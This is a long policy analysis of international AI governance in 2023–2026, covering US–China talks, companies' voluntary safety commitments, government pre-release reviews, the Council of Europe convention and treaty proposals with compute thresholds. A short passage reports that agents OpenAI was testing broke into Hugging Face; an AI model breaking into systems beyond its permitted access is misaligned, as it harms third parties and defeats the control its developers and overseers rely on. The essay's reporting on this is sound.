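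Most of the content was still undecided a week later. In 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, which has ties to state television, cited people involved in China's negotiations as saying that the two sides had left specific problems for November because time had been very short. Yuyuan Tantian thought the two sides needed to define what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents to report and how fast, and agree on what would happen if one side didn't report. An alert system can't do much until they settle those questions.

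It is unclear whether the November talks took place. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, on the same day, Bessent still expected a dialogue in Shenzhen to include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

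AI came up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the dialogue as due in November. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate round by early December. Officials may have held it quietly around the summit, or it may have been delayed. There is no public sign that anyone has used the channel or named the officials who would answer it.

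Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first described it as covering "any military decisions" and later as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. An air defence system that fires at an incoming missile on its own would break the first version but probably not the second. Xi's public message was a more general call for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Biden and Xi had made a narrower but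 clearer agreement in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent argued that competition would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, because both governments would lose from an accidental war, and keeping chips out of the talks gave each side one less reason to abandon them.

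Incident alerts are more fragile, because a government that reports an escaped model may show its main rival how capable the model is. A channel is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a telephone link had connected the two militaries since 2008. Abiri added that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and thought the natural next topic was what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

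### "Global governance" or small coalitions

American officials object to global governance of AI, not only to the wording of particular texts. At the Security Council meeting on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He had rejected global governance in the same chamber a year earlier. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain the technology, EconoTimes reported.

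One reasonable argument for this position is that American companies build many of the leading models, so a global limit would affect them first, while governments with no frontier developers would give up little by voting for strict rules. The United States could also end up worse off than with no rule if its companies complied and a rival secretly did not, as in the repeated game when violations are hard to detect.

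The objection looks different from abroad because the June order subjected Anthropic's foreign users to a decision about frontier AI by a government other than their own. People in Ottawa or Berlin who want an international institution may simply want a say in decisions that already affect them.

China, by contrast, publicly supports making the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Its foreign ministry treats the talks with Washington as one path among others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Many countries at least want to discuss AI at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation cited a UN count in which 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But China risks little by supporting the UN as long as the United States blocks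 anything binding, so its position doesn't show which limits it would accept on its own companies.

Because the two main AI powers disagree so widely, other governments have turned to smaller groups. A small group can agree on more because it can leave out governments that would weaken the text. The North Sea states did this with their declarations, and seven exporters started what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The signatories of the Call and the Paris Declaration could begin with shared tests and incident reports and let others join later.

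They have a weaker position than those exporters had because they don't control the supply of the most capable models. Their leverage is access to their customers, and if the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia all required the same tests before a company could sell a frontier model to their citizens, most developers would probably comply. In related work on climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus concluded in 2015 that a voluntary coalition tends to fall apart because countries can enjoy its benefits without joining, and that it needs some penalty on outsiders, such as a tariff, to hold together.

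Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration sets conditions on market access. Setting them would require domestic laws, and the signatories would have to accept that a developer might sometimes keep a model out of their countries. Such conditions would also do nothing about models that companies use only internally, or about open models that anyone can download.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration has both as signatories. To get both to sign, he may have to accept weaker wording, closer to that of the Bletchley Declaration.

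## Whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments

Nine companies signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026. In December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It is too early to say whether the companies will keep either set of promises. But AI companies have been making voluntary commitments to governments since 2023, and researchers who checked some of the older ones found that companies mostly kept the promises that required little of them.

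### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. The seven companies agreed to eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting the models' weights from theft, and reporting what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In its fact sheet, archived in AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said it would also write an executive order and pursue legislation, so it did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

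Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies. They split the commitments into 30 short items, each a direct quotation, and gave a company one point for each item it had publicly shown it fulfilled as worded. For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers scored every company on every item, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 and excluding leaks and news reports.

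The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single item, and the two scorers at first agreed on only 76% of their decisions. They would have agreed on about half by guessing at random, since the companies earned about half of the points.

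The weakest results were on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower one fits their other figures, because three companies scored two of the three points and the remaining two can have scored only one each. Companies can reasonably withhold some security details, since these could help a thief. The low average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward that nobody knows about won't attract reports.

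Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many received those points automatically because they don't make image or audio models. The eight that do averaged 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps to market the models.

Some companies with low scores may have complied in private, because only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish what they did. High scores don't prove good conduct either, since the evidence came from the companies themselves. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's existing practices fitted the text of the commitments better. Treaty researchers have the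 same problem when governments promise what they already planned to do.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institute did test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release later that year, so those two companies gave access late.

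The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a framework with thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also accepted a deadline of the next summit, in France in February 2025.

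*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list published shortly after that summit by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their first versions before the Seoul summit, so it can't have caused those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published within about a week of the deadline, which is fairly good evidence that the deadline affected at least the timing. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

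By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. Six of the original signatories were not among the twelve: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu. Some may have thought they had no frontier model to write about. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

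A company that had published a framework could still rewrite it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause letting it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. It said it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the other developer. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer while competitors carried on.

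Both changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which contains no exception for competitors' actions. But it lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could comply by moving a threshold that its models were about to cross. California and the EU have since put parts of the Seoul commitments into law, so later frameworks from large developers are no longer purely voluntary.

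The signatories had also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The commitments do not appoint anyone to decide whether a company has broken them.

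### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, with eleven actions on subjects such as risk management and security. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code, rather than signing it as they had signed the White House commitments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes the answers.

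About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The common format makes their answers easier to compare than sixteen companies' blog posts. But the questions are open-ended and the OECD does not verify the answers, so a company can describe its testing at length without disclosing any bad results. Companies are asked to update their reports but face no penalty if they don't. The scheme is therefore a weaker check than the Basel Committee's graded reviews.

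### The American review of unreleased models

The review that the US government and developers agreed on in 2026 grew out of separate testing agreements. That May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated older agreements. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, the center had completed more than 40 assessments, some on versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could look for national security risks.

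On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a more formal process. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency first had to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model counts as "covered". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained that a developer may then choose to give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order also called for a framework covering confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and the choice of "trusted partners" who would also get early access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

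Officials finished that framework by their deadline in early August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies that met officials at the White House on 4 August agreed to it. The White House still hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Because the threshold is also secret, outsiders can't tell which models the arrangement covers or whether a company has complied with it.

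The Next Web reported that developers can decline without penalty, and the order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the government has other powers, including export controls, which the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. Those controls were the legal basis for the June shutdown that alarmed American allies. Fortune (2026) reported that the government then worked with Anthropic to improve security before the models returned.

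The government also asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners, and the general release followed thirteen days later. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues from these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary "in name only". It does not show that Anthropic had refused a review, and the framework did not exist until August. Its argument that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic is stronger.

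Just Security made nearly the opposite complaint, that the order built a sound basis for testing models but was too weak because it wasn't binding. Both criticisms can be right, because the order itself requires nothing but export control law puts pressure on companies, much as DORA gave force to the ECB's letter to banks. Unlike DORA, though, the American framework isn't public.

### An accord that is "morally binding"

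On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promised to monitor its models with "robust internal controls", including controls to stop them from hacking into other systems. Each also promised to have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board.

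Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The outside audit improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring mechanism, but the auditors report to the company's own board, and the four steps do not include publishing the results. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments state what evidence would prove compliance and let the public check it.

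### Whether other people can use a promise

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that a public promise is useful even if the government that received it does nothing. Customers can write it into contracts, and consumer-protection agencies can treat a false promise as deception. Technology companies have faced such deception claims in the FTC's case against Zoom and Virginia's suit against X.

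Those cases involved fairly specific statements to customers about a product. Few customers chose a chatbot because of what its maker had told the president about matters such as a board committee. The argument also works best for precise promises, and the companies have mostly made vague ones. American courts tend to dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", meaning talk no reasonable buyer would rely on, and it would be much easier to prove in court that a company never hired an auditor than that its controls weren't "robust".

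The first lawsuits over autonomous AI agents seem to rely little on companies' voluntary commitments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of violating California's law against computer fraud, which applied to the company regardless of its commitments. A commitment could still help the plaintiffs in such a case, for instance as evidence of what the industry considered reasonable care.

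There is less evidence about the influence of customers. They want to know what they are paying for, which probably helps explain why every company reports its models' capabilities. They have less reason to ask how well a developer protects its model weights, because a theft would mostly harm other people.

### Competition and costly promises

Sceptics argue that competition weakens any promise that puts a company at a disadvantage. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that delays a model while its rivals don't may lose customers and staff, and the dangerous capability reaches the public anyway. The companies' record of keeping their commitments broadly fits this argument.

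| Promise | Cost to the company | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Very low | All 16 companies |
| Publish a safety framework | Low | 12 of 20 by December 2025 |
| Protect model weights | High | No public evidence from 11 of 16 |
| Stop if safeguards are inadequate | Possibly the company's lead | OpenAI and Anthropic weakened theirs |
| Delay a release for government review | Days or weeks of sales | OpenAI delayed, under pressure |

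The costs in the table are rough judgements, and the figure for weights partly reflects secrecy. The fourth row is the best evidence for the sceptics, because both companies gave their competitors' behaviour as a reason. OpenAI's testing before the Hugging Face break-in may be another example. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, staff had raised security concerns months earlier, and executives had pressed for faster testing that went ahead without adequate checks.

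Competition can also weaken a promise before anyone makes it. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May, with a 90-day review instead of a 30-day one. The White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Next Web described the 90-day review as mandatory, but Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, wrote that the draft had disclaimed any mandatory authority and "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls".

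A company can keep an expensive voluntary commitment if it cares enough. Anthropic refused to lower its own guardrails on autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, which designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. Keeping the restriction meant defying a government and risking a great deal of business. But the customer may go to a competitor. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work with the Pentagon during the dispute.

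Some developers have asked for rules that would remove this disadvantage. On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework with mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release and independent audits, according to The Decoder. This is consistent with the argument from competition, since a developer loses less by delaying a model if its rivals have to delay theirs. OpenAI may also have had other motives, because a single national law could replace stricter state laws, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones.

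## Treaties on AI, in existence and proposed

A national law like the one OpenAI asked for would make its American rivals delay their models too, but it wouldn't bind developers in China. A treaty could bind them if China joined it. No treaty in force today limits how anyone trains or releases a frontier model.

Older treaties on human rights and the conduct of war apply to AI as they do to other technologies. A few trade agreements also mention AI. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, for example, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore undertook to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI, which commits them only to try. Governments have also signed a human rights convention on AI and an agreement to set up an AI organisation in Shanghai.

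### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to protect human rights, privacy, equality and democratic processes when people develop or use AI (Council of Europe, 2024). Because parties can "maintain" existing measures, a country whose laws already provide these protections may not have to change anything.

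Some duties are more specific. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must get enough information to contest the decision, and must be able to complain to an authority. Each party must also set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance. Other duties leave parties a lot of discretion. A party must require testing before an AI system's first use only "where appropriate", and must assess whether certain uses call for a ban, but it decides for itself whether they do.

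The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address" the risks, but it can choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies and can change it at any time. This option was a compromise, because the United States and some other governments had wanted the convention to cover only public bodies. Norway chose to apply the convention's rules to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the rules through its AI Act, so the convention adds little for companies already subject to the Act.

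The convention doesn't cover national defence, and a party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention would probably not have constrained the American order that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, since the government cited national security. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which the convention also excludes unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

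A Conference of the Parties will follow up on the convention once it is in force. It can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help parties settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can't inspect anyone or impose a penalty, and no court has automatic jurisdiction over disputes. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, whereas parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits by a two-thirds vote. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

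### One ratification out of five

The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible, and a second committee began drafting one in 2022. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the ten that signed the convention on the first day. A year later, 16 countries and the EU had signed, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The European Commission proposed on 3 June 2025 that the EU join, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

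*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories and only one ratification, the EU's. The latest change it records is Albania's signature in June 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member state, so by the database's count the convention is not in force, and four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the convention would bind its parties only from 1 April 2027, because the text adds a waiting period of more than three months.

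Some websites have reported ratifications that do not appear in the Dutch record. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) stated that Britain, France and Norway had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Dutch record lists none of these ratifications, and France has not signed separately from the EU.

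Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped to draft the convention, according to a note by the Council's treaty office (Council of Europe, 2025). Five of them have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and ratification is unlikely for now because that administration's successor opposes global governance. Signing still has a small legal effect, because a signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify it. The convention's duties are so general, however, that it is hard to say what would defeat its purpose.

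### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement had 29 signatories, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and many African and Asian countries, according to Stan (*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

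Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's convention, so the two groups of signatories are not entirely separate. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and Xinhua reported three days later that China was the first country to do so and that the organisation had 38 founding members.

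The agreement is a treaty, but governments have described the organisation's aims rather than any restrictions on members. It creates an independent intergovernmental body to promote cooperation on AI and its "healthy, orderly development". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim. China's foreign ministry wants the body to focus on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries. None of these descriptions mentions limits on AI models, inspections or a duty to report incidents. Members of such bodies usually agree to take part in meetings, share the costs and give staff legal immunities, and the duties here are probably similar.

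The organisation could still become important. It gives China a permanent secretariat on its own territory, and members may later negotiate standards or further treaties there. For now, a government that joins doesn't have to change how its companies build AI, so the agreement's binding form is weak evidence of whether its members would accept limits.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

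Since 2014, governments have met under a 1980 UN convention on conventional weapons to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, and left open whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the same date.

A week-long conference on AI weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a treaty. According to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the participants agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried and failed to start negotiations on a set of rules. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people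 could also see the glass as half empty.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single formal objection defeats a proposal. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language and noted that most countries supported work towards a treaty. With majority voting, those countries would probably have secured treaty negotiations. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. But the resolution called for little more than further talks, and some governments that voted for it might have opposed a ban.

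The rule also affects texts that nobody blocks. Because a single objection can end the process, negotiators have a reason to remove whatever a military power dislikes before the text comes up for a decision, and the remaining text tends to be an agreement to keep talking.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as governments did with landmines. In October 1996, after talks under the convention had produced only partial restrictions on mines, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a complete ban, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and they might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might still put pressure on outsiders by making the weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build the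 most advanced ones. The convention's consensus rule keeps those countries in the negotiations but lets them block or weaken any agreement.

### How long agreement takes

| Agreement | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel for AI incidents (non-binding) | September 2026 | Announced that month | 6 days |
| Shanghai organisation | July 2025 | Signed July 2026 | Just under 1 year |
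| Landmine ban | October 1996 | Signed December 1997 | 14 months |
| Council of Europe convention | 2019 | Signed September 2024 | About 5 years |
| START nuclear treaty | 1982 | Signed July 1991 | 9 years |
| Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | No mandate for binding rules by November 2026 | Over 12 years |

The fastest agreement in the table, a channel between China and the US, is not binding. The two governments announced it on 26 September (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*) but left nearly all the details for later, and officials may have prepared it quietly beforehand.

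The other cases were all treaties or possible treaties, so legal form doesn't explain the differences among them. The Shanghai agreement was quick, probably because it required little of its members and nobody who disliked it had to join. The landmine ban required a lot, but the reluctant powers didn't join. The slow cases involved real restraints, or the prospect of them, and participants who could delay the result. A treaty to limit frontier AI would need both real restraints and the participation of the United States and China, so START is a more realistic comparison than the Shanghai agreement.

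Treaties can also take years to enter into force after they are signed. START took more than three, and the Council of Europe's convention is still not in force after more than two. When the first committee on the convention met in 2019, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page. The finished text doesn't mention general-purpose models.

### Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI

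In September 2026, the leaders behind the Call for Control asked governments to explore an international institution for AI. Researchers and lawyers have proposed more specific arrangements. Most start from computing power, because advanced chips are easier to find and count than software. The United Nations' scientific advisers wrote in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks.

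The strictest detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considers safe.

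Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, prefer a conditional treaty. Above a threshold of computing power, developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. Development would pause if AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, they explain in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory's post introducing the paper. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore sign the same treaty. They would still have to trust the institutes' judgement and give the institutes powers that Britain's, for one, lacks.

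Two other proposals would restrict access to chips to make countries join. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on frontier AI, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips agree to limits on computation and restrict exports to countries that stay out.

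| Proposal | What triggers the rules | Main check | Pressure on countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10²² operations, ban above 10²⁴ | Tracking chips, inspectors on site | Sanctions, in extreme cases force |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A threshold of computing power | Audits of developers | A pause if risks are unacceptable |
| Belfield | National rules tied to computing power | International agency | No advanced chips |
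| *Keep the Future Human* | Agreed limits on computation | Reports from the hardware itself | No advanced chips |

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published the most recent proposal in two parts. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. The first claim depends heavily on the second because, in the model of repeated cooperation, a government that would gain a lot by cheating has little reason to hold back unless the other side is likely to catch it.

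### Thresholds and the sixteen-chip rule

The MIRI draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations a computer makes. A developer could train freely up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need approval, and inspectors could monitor and pause the training. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* adds a separate ban on using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training that improves an existing model.

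These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by one estimate about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also banned training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, but regulated smaller ones from 10²¹. Nobody knows at what amount of compute training becomes dangerous, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

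To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices on the chips that could show what the chips were doing.

A rough calculation shows what the sixteen-chip rule can achieve. At half its peak speed in a common number format, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them perform 8 × 10¹⁵. The time they need is the limit divided by this speed:

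| Limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | About 2 weeks |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | About 5 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | About 4 years |

A legal, unmonitored cluster would need years to reach the main ban's threshold, though lower-precision arithmetic could halve that time. But the same cluster could exceed the post-training limit within months. A hundred such clusters could reach 10²⁴ operations in two weeks if they could exchange data efficiently, which explains why the draft also restricts research on training across scattered computers.

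Better algorithms are a bigger problem for any fixed threshold. If developers learn each year to get the same result from a third of the computing power, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. The draft therefore lets a technical body lower the thresholds, and bans research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This research is harder to inspect than chips because an idea can be stored on one person's laptop. The draft proposes detecting it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which are likely to catch large programmes much more often than small ones.

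### Penalties, and who decides

Under the MIRI draft, a country has five days to answer a question about its compliance. If the Executive Council confirms a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that a government or company is trying to build superintelligence, members may also impose trade restrictions and visa bans and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. The Council would review any such attacks. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

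This exit rule addresses a weakness of ordinary agreements, under which a country can prepare in secret and then leave with a lead. But a government would have to help dismantle its own capacity just when it has decided it no longer wants the agreement, and it is hard to see what would make a great power comply.

The Council has a similar difficulty, since it consists at first of the United States and China and acts unanimously. On the summary's description, either could apparently block a finding against itself, as the Soviet Union could in the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention. A veto would not necessarily hide a violation, because each country would also rely on its own intelligence services and on its inspectors at the other's facilities. Enforcement between the two would then depend on what each could do alone, mainly imposing sanctions or resuming its own development.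 Permission to use force is the most controversial part of the draft, since an attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent. MIRI replies that states might attack such projects anyway, and that agreed procedures give them alternatives.

### Would it be feasible, fast enough and widely joined?

Sceptics doubt that inspectors could ever verify compliance with an AI treaty well enough. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares the problem with the nuclear test ban talks, which ended in 1963 with a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections. Governments had argued over the number of inspections, but their figures were based on how much doubt each would accept politically rather than on science. The article is fairly hopeful about the first step on AI, because data centres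 and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could require records of how companies use them. Governments would still have to decide how many undetected chips they would accept.

Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the agreement would hurt industry and financial markets and create some openings for authoritarian control. They consider these risks smaller than those of an AI race. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will reasonably weigh them differently.

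One objection to a treaty on AI is that the technology will have changed by the time governments finish negotiating. Scher and colleagues partly agree. In November 2025 they thought their proposed treaty would work technically if governments adopted it then, but warned that better models or methods could make it less effective. They also expect verification to become harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. The slow pace of negotiations is therefore a reason to doubt that the treaty would arrive in time, and to start preparing it early.

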